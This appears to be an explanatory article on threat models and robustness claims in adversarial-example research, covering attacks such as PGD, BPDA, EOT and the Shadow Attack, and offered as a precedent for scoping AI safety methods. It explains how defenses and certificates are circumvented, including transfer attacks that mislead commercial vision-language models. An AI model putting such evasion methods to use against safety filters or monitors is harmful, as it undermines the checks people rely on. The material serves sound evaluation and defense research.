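# Threat models in adversarial defenses as a precedent for scoping AI safety methods

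## What a threat model is and how a defense can fail against a new attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had correctly labelled a panda with 57.7% confidence. They moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image can record, and GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look identical to a person.

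For each pixel value, the researchers computed which direction would raise the network's error and moved the value that way. They called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They explained that it works because many tiny effects add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in its worst direction shifts the output by ε × m × n. This shift grows with the number of inputs, and a photograph has many.

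Researchers have since proposed hundreds of defenses. In many cases, a paper reports that a defense holds against the known attacks, and soon afterwards somebody publishes a new attack that breaks it. The new attack may have done something the defense's authors never claimed to resist, or it may have been the kind of attack they said would fail, in which case their claim was false from the start. The same ambiguity arises when an AI safety method (a training procedure, monitor or filter meant to reduce a harmful behavior of an AI system) passes its tests and then fails a new one. In both fields, nobody can tell which happened without knowing what the authors claimed.

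### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

In research on adversarial defenses, a claim of robustness starts from a threat model, which states the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker the defense is meant to resist. The guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense.

The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Sometimes one kind of error matters much more than another. Someone running a malware detector, for example, worries mainly about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

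A threat model must limit the attacker's capabilities, because an attacker who can do anything always wins, for example by flipping bits in the network's stored weights or painting over the object in the image. Most work on images therefore allows only small changes. The attacker may replace a picture x with any picture x′ whose distance from x is at most ε, called the perturbation budget. What ε means depends on the distance used. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, while the ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits are a poor match for real attackers, who have no reason to keep the ℓ∞ distance small. They defend the limits as precise enough to measure, and add that a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

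Threat models usually divide the attacker's knowledge into white-box access, where the attacker sees the whole model and the defense, and black-box access, where the attacker sees only what the system returns to queries. Carlini and colleagues hold that in both cases the attacker should know how the defense works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, named after the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must remain secure even if it falls into enemy hands. The principle still allows a secret key, because a key is easy to change after a leak, while the design of a system that thousands of people use is not.

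Carlini and colleagues apply the exception to machine learning under two conditions. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. If the system draws new random numbers for each input, those numbers qualify as long as the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output does not qualify, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

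*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) argues that a threat model should not limit the attacker's computing time. If finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds on one defense and one second on another, they argue, the slower one is no more robust. The paper also gives an example of a claim complete enough for others to try to disprove: 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full white-box access and stays within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an image file.

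### Robust accuracy and what a new attack can show

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly when each faces the worst attack in a given set. Call the set A. Let f(a(x)) be 1 if the model still gives the right label after attack a has altered input x, and 0 if it does not. Then

R(A) = the average over inputs x of [ the minimum over attacks a in A of f(a(x)) ].

The evaluator takes the worst result across all attacks for each input, then averages these over the test set. Averaging each attack's results over the whole test set first and reporting the lowest average makes the defense look stronger, because different attacks succeed on different inputs.

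Adding attacks to A can never raise R(A). For each input, the minimum over a larger set is the same or lower, so the average is too. Let T be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, and E the handful that the authors ran. If E lies inside T, then R(T) ≤ R(E), so the published score is an upper bound on the score that the claim is about.

Nobody can close that gap by testing every allowed change. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color images, has 3,072 pixel values. A budget of 8 brightness steps allows up to 17 settings for each value, so one picture can have as many as 17 to the power 3,072 versions, a number with 3,780 digits. Random sampling helps little. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have about a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

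Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast this with ordinary testing. Average accuracy on a random sample of images is an unbiased estimate of accuracy in general, whereas a score against one chosen attack is always biased in the defender's favor. They call the size of this bias the model's obscurity to that attack, and it can be very large. One of their examples is a filter that cleans up images before classification and that had won a competition for defenses. To test their replication of it, they altered ImageNet photographs, within a budget of 2 brightness steps, to fool the same classifier without the filter. With the filter, accuracy on these images was 75%. When they attacked the filter and classifier together as one network, accuracy fell to 0%.

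This notation distinguishes two ways a defense can fail against a new attack. Suppose the authors claim that R(T) is at least c, and a new attack a succeeds on some inputs. If a lies outside T, the claim is unaffected because R(T) never included a. This is a scope limit, a failure on a case that the stated claim never covered. If a lies inside T and R(E ∪ {a}) is below c, then R(T) is also below c and the claim is false. This is an in-scope failure. Authors often claim exactly the score they measured, in which case a single success inside T on an input that had survived E refutes the claim. If they claim less than they measured, a new attack inside T can lower the upper bound on R(T) without refuting the claim.

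In a hypothetical example, a defended classifier labels ten images correctly when nobody attacks it. Its developers run two attacks, P and Q, and claim 70% robust accuracy against any white-box attacker who changes each pixel value by at most 8 steps. Other people then try two more attacks.

| Attack (invented) | Inside the threat model? | Images it fools | Upper bound on R(T) so far |
|---|---|---|---|
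| P, by the authors | Yes | 1, 2 | 80% |
| Q, by the authors | Yes | 2, 3 | 70% |
| Rotating the picture | No, pixel values change by far more than 8 steps | 1 to 9 | 70% |
| N, a new search method | Yes | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40% |

P and Q each leave eight of the ten images correctly classified, so the lowest accuracy under a single attack is 80%. Only seven images survive both attacks, so the per-image figure is 70%. The rotation fools nine images but doesn't refute the claim, because it is outside the threat model. N is inside the threat model and fools four images, three of which had survived P and Q. This lowers the per-image figure to 40% and refutes the claim. The number of images an attack fools therefore doesn't show which kind of failure has occurred. The 40% is also only an upper bound, which the next attack may lower.

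### Two causes of an inflated score

When R(E) is far above R(T), the attack may be the cause. An attack is a search for an adversarial example, and it can fail even when one exists. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small FGSM-like steps and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows how easily PGD can be made to fail.

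A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest, so multiplying all the scores by the same positive number changes no decision, but it does change the slope that PGD follows. With very large scores, the network's probability for its chosen class gets so close to 1 that the computed slope rounds to zero, and the attack has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on a published CIFAR-10 classifier with this property. The slope was zero for almost every pixel value, and the attack was ineffective. When they divided the scores by constants of up to 1,000 and ran it again, the measured robust accuracy fell sharply because the attack worked better, even though the classifier's decisions were the same.

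Croce and Hein combined four attacks that need no hand-tuning into a package called AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. The version that uses slightly more compute gave lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

A defense can also fail because it has adapted to the attacks in E. This can happen in adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples generated during training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on FGSM examples with a budget of 8 steps. It classified 85.18% of clean images correctly, but 0.00% of images under PGD at the same budget. The model had learned to withstand only FGSM, the attack it was trained on. The failure was not a scope limit, because both attacks were inside the threat model.

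"Fast is better than free" argues that plain FGSM training fails because it moves each pixel value by the full budget or not at all, so the model is never trained on anything in between. Starting each FGSM step from a random point inside the budget raised accuracy under PGD to 44.01%. The paper concludes that training examples "need to span the entire threat model".

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) tracks the same breakdown during training. At around the thirteenth pass through the training data, accuracy against FGSM suddenly jumps and accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack drops just as suddenly. Accuracy against FGSM jumps on the test images as well as the training images. Testing on images withheld from training, the standard safeguard against overfitting, therefore did not reveal the breakdown, and detecting it required a different attack.

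People can produce the same effect without a training algorithm by revising a design until every attack on their list fails and then reporting the results on that list. Both cases are called overfitting to the evaluation, which means that a good score on the attacks or tests used in development does not carry over to new ones covered by the same claim. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing with the attack used in training, even when it is the strongest one known, because it is probably no longer the strongest against a model tuned to it.

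The two causes can look alike from outside, and both can involve gradient masking, where a defense hides the slope that attack algorithms follow, so attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. But the two causes need different fixes. A badly optimized attack is a measurement fault that a careful evaluator can fix without changing the defense. If the defense has adapted to its tests, an attack that runs correctly may still be uninformative, and the evaluator needs attacks that were not used during development.

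### Which attacks count as a break

Carlini and colleagues turn the distinction into a rule that an attack paper must evaluate a defense under the threat model stated in the defense paper. Suppose a defense paper claims robustness to changes of ℓ2 size up to 1.5. Adversarial examples of ℓ2 size below 1.5 break the defense. Examples of ℓ∞ size below 0.1 break it only if they also meet the ℓ2 limit, which they may easily exceed. For instance, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 5.5. Examples that exceed the limit don't refute the paper's claim, but Carlini and colleagues still consider them useful to publish because they show readers that the defense may have limited value in practice.

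Athalye and colleagues write that finding imperceptible adversarial examples is often easy if one ignores the threat model, but that such examples would not have disproved the claims made for the defenses. They kept to each defense's threat model, so they could show that the claims were incorrect.

The rule rests on the idea that a scientific claim must be one that some experiment could contradict. Without a threat model, Carlini and colleagues say, a defense claim is often either unfalsifiable or trivially false. For example, "this classifier is robust to adversarial examples" specifies neither a distance measure nor a limit on the size of the change. Taken literally, the claim is false, because an ℓ∞ change of 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform gray rectangle, on which no classifier can do better than guess. A more charitable reading makes the claim impossible to refute, because its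 proponents can answer each successful attack by saying that they never meant that sort of change. Avoiding both problems requires specifying in advance which changes the claim covers.

The rule could reward timid claims, because a defense is very hard to break if its authors claim only that it stops an attacker who has never heard of it. The guide therefore puts conditions on the threat model itself. If the motive is security, the threat model must describe a realistic adversary, and Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Athalye and colleagues would grant every attacker at least the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries. A threat model can therefore be criticized as too narrow to matter. That criticism is fair and often more important than the criticism that the claim is false, but the two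 need different evidence. Authors who advertise a general-purpose defense should also expect tests with rotations and random noise, and cannot dismiss those tests afterwards.

### Adaptive attacks

A threat model defines what an attacker may do to the input and what the attacker may know, but it does not limit which algorithms the attacker may use. A claim that a defense is robust under a threat model therefore covers every attack within those limits, including attacks developed after the defense is published. This makes the defender's task harder than the attacker's, because the defender has to show that no permitted attack works, while the attacker needs to find only one that does.

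In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) uses a toy cipher to show why resisting existing attacks is little evidence that a defense is secure. Rot-13 encrypts a message by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the attack on it moves each letter back by 13. If the cipher moves letters 14 places instead, that attack fails every time, but the cipher is no more secure. Carlini adds that resisting only existing attacks was already a solved problem, since well over half of the more than 200 defense papers then in circulation had done it.

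A static attack is fixed before the defense is built, like the shift by 13. An adaptive attack is designed after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. Its designer considers why the usual attacks might fail against that defense and builds one that avoids those problems. AutoAttack is strong but static, and Croce and Hein offer it only as a minimum test. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) introduced a tool that searches for a suitable attack on each defense separately. On 10 of 24 defenses, it produced between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack.

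Researchers disagree about whether software can fully automate adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues insist in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that it cannot, and that these attacks always need tailoring by hand. The 2021 tool weakens that claim but doesn't refute it, because the tool recombines techniques that people had already devised for earlier defenses and could fail against a defense that breaks in a new way. In practice, researchers still use the fixed package, AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026) cites the 2019 guide's call for adaptive and diverse attacks, and measures robustness by running AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model.

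An adaptive attack is one more member of E, so it can lower the bound or leave it unchanged, but it can't prove the claim, even if it fails. It does provide an independent test, because the designers could not have tuned the defense to an attack that came afterwards. Athalye and colleagues compare it to the final run on test data in ordinary machine learning, and the same restriction applies. Once the designers change the defense in response to the result, that attack has become part of development, and the revised defense needs to be tested against a new one.

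## Adversarial training holds under one distance measure and fails under others

Adversarial training is a rare case of a defense whose main claim survived outside attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

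Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a picture and y for its correct label. L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse, and S is the set of changes δ that the threat model allows. The attacker solves the maximum inside the brackets by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the minimum outside by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, for each batch of pictures, the training program runs PGD on every picture from a random starting point inside the budget, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures.

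If the program could solve the inner problem exactly, a small enough loss would guarantee that no allowed change fools the network. PGD only approximates the solution, so Mądry and colleagues checked how much it might miss. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few test pictures. The runs ended at many different altered pictures, but with nearly the same loss and no outliers, so they conjectured that no other attack that follows the slope of the loss would do much better than PGD. The conjecture applies only to attacks that search within S.

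Their S limits how much any single pixel value can change, which is the ℓ∞ budget. They trained and tested one network on MNIST, a set of grayscale handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, using ε = 0.3. It classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under their strongest attack, which ran 100 PGD steps from each of 20 starting points. For CIFAR-10, ε was 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Accuracy was 87.3% without an attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, a result they called "still far from satisfactory". They invited other researchers to attack both networks.

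Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses in 2018, including the CIFAR-10 defense, and broke most of them. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about the same 8 steps, the CIFAR-10 defense kept 47% accuracy. This was slightly above the 45.8% in the original paper, so their attack found no weakness that the paper's own tests had missed. They wrote that their results did not invalidate the paper's claims, and that its evaluation already included all of their checks for gradient masking.

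A later attack within the same budget lowered the MNIST figure from 89.3% to 88.79%, as Schott, Rauber and colleagues note in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). The original figure was therefore about half a point too high as a claim about every allowed attack, but Mądry and colleagues had been careful to claim more than 89% only against the attacks in their own test suite.

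### Attacks that ignored the pixel limit

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, deliberately dropped the limit of 0.3 per pixel, which they considered unrealistic. Their attack, called EAD, searches for a change δ that minimizes

c × f(x + δ) + β × ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂².

The term f is low when a network confidently gives a wrong label. The constants c and β are weights. ‖δ‖₁ is the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes, and ‖δ‖₂ is the ℓ2 distance. Compared with an ℓ2 penalty alone, the ℓ1 term favors large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many.

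Sharma and Chen built their altered digits on three undefended networks of the same design and then tested them on the defended one, so they never needed its weights. On 1,000 test digits, the mildest setting fooled the defended network 39.9% of the time, but only 4.9% without the ℓ1 term. Settings that required a more confident error on the undefended networks fooled it 94.5% and 99.8% of the time. The largest change to a single pixel averaged 0.8 in the mildest setting and nearly 1 in the others, far above the claimed limit of 0.3.

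Schott and colleagues ran a wide range of attacks on the same network under three distance measures, including ℓ0, which counts the changed pixels. For each digit, they kept the best result from any attack.

| Limit on the change | Accuracy of an undefended network | Accuracy of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 | 0% | 88% |
| ℓ2 distance of 1.5 | 8% | 35% |
| ℓ0 distance of 12 pixels | 19% | 0% |

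The adversarially trained network did worse than the undefended one against changes to a few pixels. Changing a median of four pixels fooled it, compared with nine for the undefended one. A simple attack found these changes by scattering black and white pixels over the digit until the network made a mistake, then restoring the original pixels one by one as long as the network's label stayed wrong.

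Schott and colleagues conclude that the defense "overfits" on the ℓ∞ distance. The network still classified 88% of digits correctly under changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the range its main claim covers, so it did not overfit to the evaluation. The low scores under the other two distances show a limit in scope, because the claim never covered those changes.

The 2017 paper's main claim held, but a side claim about ℓ2 changes turned out to be false. Mądry and colleagues wrote that their MNIST network also had "quite good accuracy" under ℓ2 changes as large as 4.5. They had tested this with PGD, and their plots showed a median ℓ2 change above 5 to fool the network. Schott and colleagues reduced that median to 1.4 with an attack that uses only the network's final label.

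Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explain why PGD missed this. They examined an MNIST network trained in the same way and found that its first layer had learned a threshold. The layer outputs zero for pixel values below about 0.3 and passes on only the part above that. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are 0, so an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can't push them past the threshold. An ℓ2 attacker can raise a few of them well past it. But the gradient is zero below the threshold, so PGD has no direction to follow. This is called gradient masking, and it affected only the distance measures that the network had not been trained on.

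### Why a limit on each pixel does not cover changes to a few pixels

An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. With ε = 0.3, the pictures an attacker may use form a box in 784 dimensions that extends 0.3 from the original in each direction. (The limits of black and white cut off part of the box, which doesn't matter for the comparison.) Consider two changes, one spread over the whole picture and one confined to four pixels:

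| Change | Largest single change (ℓ∞) | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 pixels by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 | 0.3 × 784 = 235.2 |
| Four pixels by 1 | 1 | √4 = 2 | 4 |

The change to all the pixels is inside the box, even though it is more than four times as large as the four-pixel change in ℓ2 distance and almost 59 times as large in ℓ1 distance. The four-pixel change is outside because each of its pixels changes by more than three times the limit. In ℓ2 distance, the corners of the box are 8.4 from the original picture, but the centers of its faces are only 0.3 away. A change concentrated on a few pixels goes toward a face and soon leaves the box.

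The same arithmetic applies to an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, the limit in Schott and colleagues' table. Spread evenly over k pixels, this budget changes each by 1.5/√k, which stays within the box's limit of 0.3 only if k is at least 25. An attacker who uses the whole budget on fewer pixels leaves the box. The threshold that Tramèr and Boneh found protects black pixels almost perfectly against changes inside the box, but it gives almost no protection when a black pixel turns white.

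### The cost of covering several distances

One possible remedy is to enlarge S until it includes the successful attacks. Sharma and Chen tried this by retraining the MNIST network with larger pixel budgets. With a budget of 0.4, the network's accuracy fell to 11.35% even on unaltered digits, about what a network gets by giving every digit the same label.

Tramèr and Boneh kept the box and added other shapes to S. They first proved, for a simple artificial task, that a classifier can't always resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes. The task is to predict a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label. Each of d weak features equals the label times a small number η, plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

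With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, the weak features add up to an average of 200 in the direction of the label, with noise of about 100. A classifier that uses their sum is therefore right about 98% of the time without an attack. An ℓ∞ attacker defeats it by shifting every weak feature by 0.04, but that shift has a total ℓ1 distance of 400, which is too large for an attacker with a small ℓ1 budget. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands the 0.04 shift, but an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can defeat it by moving that feature from +1 to −1. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this task can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attackers.

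The conflict also appears on real images, though it is less extreme. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used an ℓ∞ budget of 4 brightness steps and a total ℓ1 budget of 2,000 steps. A network trained only on ℓ∞ changes kept 71.0% accuracy against them, but 16.4% when the attacker could choose either kind of change for each picture. Their best network trained on both kinds reached 61.1% against that attacker. A network trained and tested only on ℓ1 changes reached 66.2%, so without any conflict a single network could have reached 66.2% against both. On MNIST, a network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes together kept only about 50%, partly because it had again learned to mask its gradients. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that Tramèr and Boneh mention no random restarts for some of these attacks, so the true figures may be lower.

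The computation needed for training also grows in proportion to the number of kinds of change, and the wider claim still has a limit. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist both small pixel changes and small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to pick one kind for each picture, but fell to 56.0% when the attacker could mix the two, for example by using half the pixel budget and half the rotation budget. A claim of robustness to either kind of change therefore doesn't cover a mix of both, which is another scope limit.

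### Certified defenses and the Shadow Attack

The evidence for adversarial training is that many attempts to break it have failed, but a better attack inside the 0.3 limit remains possible. A certified defense tries to prove, for a given picture, that every picture within a certain distance gets the same label. If the proof is sound, any successful attack must go beyond that distance. Ordinary testing gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the share of pictures that a defense both labels correctly and certifies gives a lower bound.

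Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) built such an attack in *Breaking certified defenses*. One target was randomized smoothing, which makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, labels each copy with an ordinary classifier, and counts the labels as votes. The more the votes agree, the larger the certified ℓ2 distance. If the vote is too close, the system declines to answer.

The Shadow Attack has no fixed distance limit. It searches for a change that raises the classifier's error, with penalties for shifting the average color, adding rough texture and treating the red, green and blue channels differently. The result is a smooth lightening or darkening, like a soft shadow, that people barely notice even though its ℓ2 distance is large. The search also requires hundreds of noisy copies of the altered picture to receive the same wrong label, so that the system certifies that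 label.

In one example, the system certified an original photograph to a distance of 0.13. It gave the altered version a wrong label with a certificate of 0.24. Both certificates are true. The system gives every picture within 0.13 of the original the same label as the original, and every picture within 0.24 of the altered version the same wrong label. The original has a different label, so it must be more than 0.24 away from the altered version.

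A version of the attack restricted to gray shadows succeeded on 98.5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures for which the system gave an answer. At a medium noise setting, the altered pictures received an average certified distance of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural pictures. But on ImageNet, the altered pictures had a negligible advantage at the lowest noise setting and received smaller certified distances than natural ones at the two higher settings.

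Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CROWN-IBP, which certifies against ℓ∞ changes by calculating how far a small change can spread through a network's layers. With a budget of 8 brightness steps, the smaller CIFAR-10 networks gave a correct label and a certificate to about 28% of natural pictures on average. They gave a wrong label and a certificate to about 33% of the attacked ones, so a certificate was a poor sign that the label was right.

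Ghiasi and colleagues say that the certificates remain "technically correct". Other researchers describe the result less consistently. The current text of *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) places the altered pictures "technically outside the adversarial model" but still says that the attack bypasses the defense. Both descriptions make sense if "the defense" means the proof in one and the user's protection in the other. The proof covers small changes around whatever picture the system receives, so it does not show the user that nobody has tampered with that picture.

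### Whether small-distance threat models are worth testing

If a defense can do what it claims and still protect so little, the claim may be the wrong one to make. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this objection to well over fifty defense papers. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep an altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the video or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer composes an image from scratch, so there is no original to match. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

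They add that a small distance is a poor measure even of whether a change is invisible. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but it turns dark pixels light and light pixels dark along every sharp edge. For most pictures, that is a large change under any of the usual distance measures.

Carlini and colleagues reply that a classifier that fails this narrow test will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. That is true by definition when the realistic attacker can do everything the attacker in the test can. Some realistic attackers, though, such as the person filming a television screen, can make large changes but can't adjust individual pixels by a few brightness steps. For attackers like this, the claim is an empirical prediction that could be wrong.

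Recent evidence supports the prediction in at least one setting. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They had no access to these models' weights, so they ran ordinary PGD on public image models and used the resulting images against the commercial ones, mostly changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps. In one experiment, they altered photographs of ten public figures to make the models identify each person as one of the other nine. The four models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases and named the intended person in 22% to 54%.

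Gilmer and colleagues could not find an example of this sort in 2018. The person reading the model's answer is often looking at the same image, so a visible alteration would reveal the attack. Zhang and colleagues concede that stickers and similar crude methods work just as well in many other settings.

The narrow test is also far from solved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the 98 CIFAR-10 models that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists for the 8-step ℓ∞ budget. The best model keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, up from the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured with PGD in 2017. It labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. All 98 models date from 2018 to 2024, so the list shows no progress in 2025 or the first half of 2026. The best model still mislabels about a quarter of the pictures under attacks that its threat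 model allows, and by the argument of Carlini and colleagues, that is reason enough to distrust it against stronger attackers.

A high score on the narrow test gives much less information than a low one. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the same leaderboard and reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points when each model is scored by its worst result across several distances. Adversarial training on MNIST is a starker example. Its failure against changes to a few pixels shows the limits of the defense's scope but does not refute the claim about changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Against attackers who can repaint a dozen pixels, however, the undefended network is the better choice, because it still classifies 19% of the digits correctly while the defended one gets none right.

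## Defenses of 2018 and 2020 broken inside their own threat models

The main claim for adversarial training held up, but the claims for most of the defenses published alongside it did not. The nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues attacked all appeared at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, with claims of white-box robustness but no proof. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.031, except for cascade adversarial training (a variant of adversarial training), where it was 0.015. A dash means Athalye and colleagues quote no claimed figure.

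| Defense | Images and distance | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, ℓ2 | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | – | 0% |
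| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 | over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 16% | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues count six defenses as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. All seven are in-scope failures, because the attacks stayed within each paper's budget and used only knowledge the paper allowed the attacker.

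LID is the least clear case. It flags a picture as suspicious by comparing the network's internal values for it with those for normal pictures. Its designers said they had not meant it as a defense, but they had also reported that an attack adapted to it never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues built pictures that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, without trying to evade LID. It passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures.

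The input-transformation defense may be stronger, as its designers suggested, against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it rebuilds a picture. That is a narrower claim than the white-box claim that failed.

### Three ways to hide the slope

A network can learn gradient masking by accident during training. Athalye and colleagues call the masking "obfuscated gradients" when a defense's design makes it inevitable. All seven broken defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, in one of three forms.

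Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains a step with no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel nearly always leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

Stochastic gradients depend on random numbers that the defense draws each time it runs. For example, one defense resizes every image by a random amount and pads it with a random border. The gradient for one size and border poorly predicts the gradient for the next.

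Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defenses that run a network many times in a row. PixelDefend uses a generative model to modify an image before classifying it, and Defense-GAN searches for the closest image that its generator can produce. The gradient through these repeated steps is a product of many factors. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step shrinks it to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 makes it grow almost 14,000-fold.

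### An attack worked step by step

One of the input transformations, bit-depth reduction, rounds each pixel value to a coarser scale. If g is the rounding step and f is the classifier, the defended system computes f(g(x)). By the chain rule, its slope is the slope of f at the rounded picture times the slope of g. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the product is zero and PGD can't change the picture.

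But g was meant to leave the picture looking much the same, so g(x) is close to x. The identity function, which returns x unchanged, has a slope of 1. The attacker therefore runs the real system forwards, including the rounding, and treats g as the identity only when computing the slope backwards. This gives the slope of f at the rounded picture.

In an invented example with two pixels, g rounds to the nearest 0.1 and f computes the score 2 × (first pixel) − 3 × (second pixel) + 0.3. A positive score gives the right label. The attacker has a budget of 0.08 and takes steps of 0.04. The borrowed slope is 2 for the first pixel and −3 for the second, so the attacker lowers the first and raises the second.

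| Step | Pixel values | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.52 and 0.30 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.48 and 0.34 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.44 and 0.38 | 0.4 and 0.4 | −0.1 |

The first step appears to have no effect because both pixels still round to the same values. The second step moves both pixels across a rounding boundary and changes the label. In a real network, the substitute slope is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack often needs more steps than usual.

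Athalye and colleagues call the technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Any smooth function that resembles the awkward step can replace it on the backward pass, but the forward pass must keep the real step. For thermometer encoding, they used a ramp in place of each jump from 0 to 1. When they replaced the real step on both passes, the attack became many times weaker against thermometer encoding and useless against PixelDefend.

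Athalye and colleagues attacked random defenses by averaging the slope over many draws of the random numbers, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The designers of random resizing had attacked only a small, fixed set of sizes and borders, and had dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". Using EOT, Athalye and colleagues made the classifier assign their chosen wrong label to 100% of the pictures.

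Defense-GAN held up better than the others, partly through luck. Adversarial examples exist among the images its generator can produce, so a perfect version of the defense would return them unchanged and have 0% accuracy. The real version only approximates the closest such image, and its errors disrupt many of the attacker's changes.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking. The reasoning behind all five is that adding attacks to a set can never raise robust accuracy. If a search through a large set of altered pictures finds fewer adversarial examples than a search through a subset of it, the larger search must have missed some.

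| Warning sign | Smaller set | Larger set that contains it |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps | Pictures within reach of one step | Pictures within reach of many steps |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | Attacks that use only queries | Attacks that may also use the weights |
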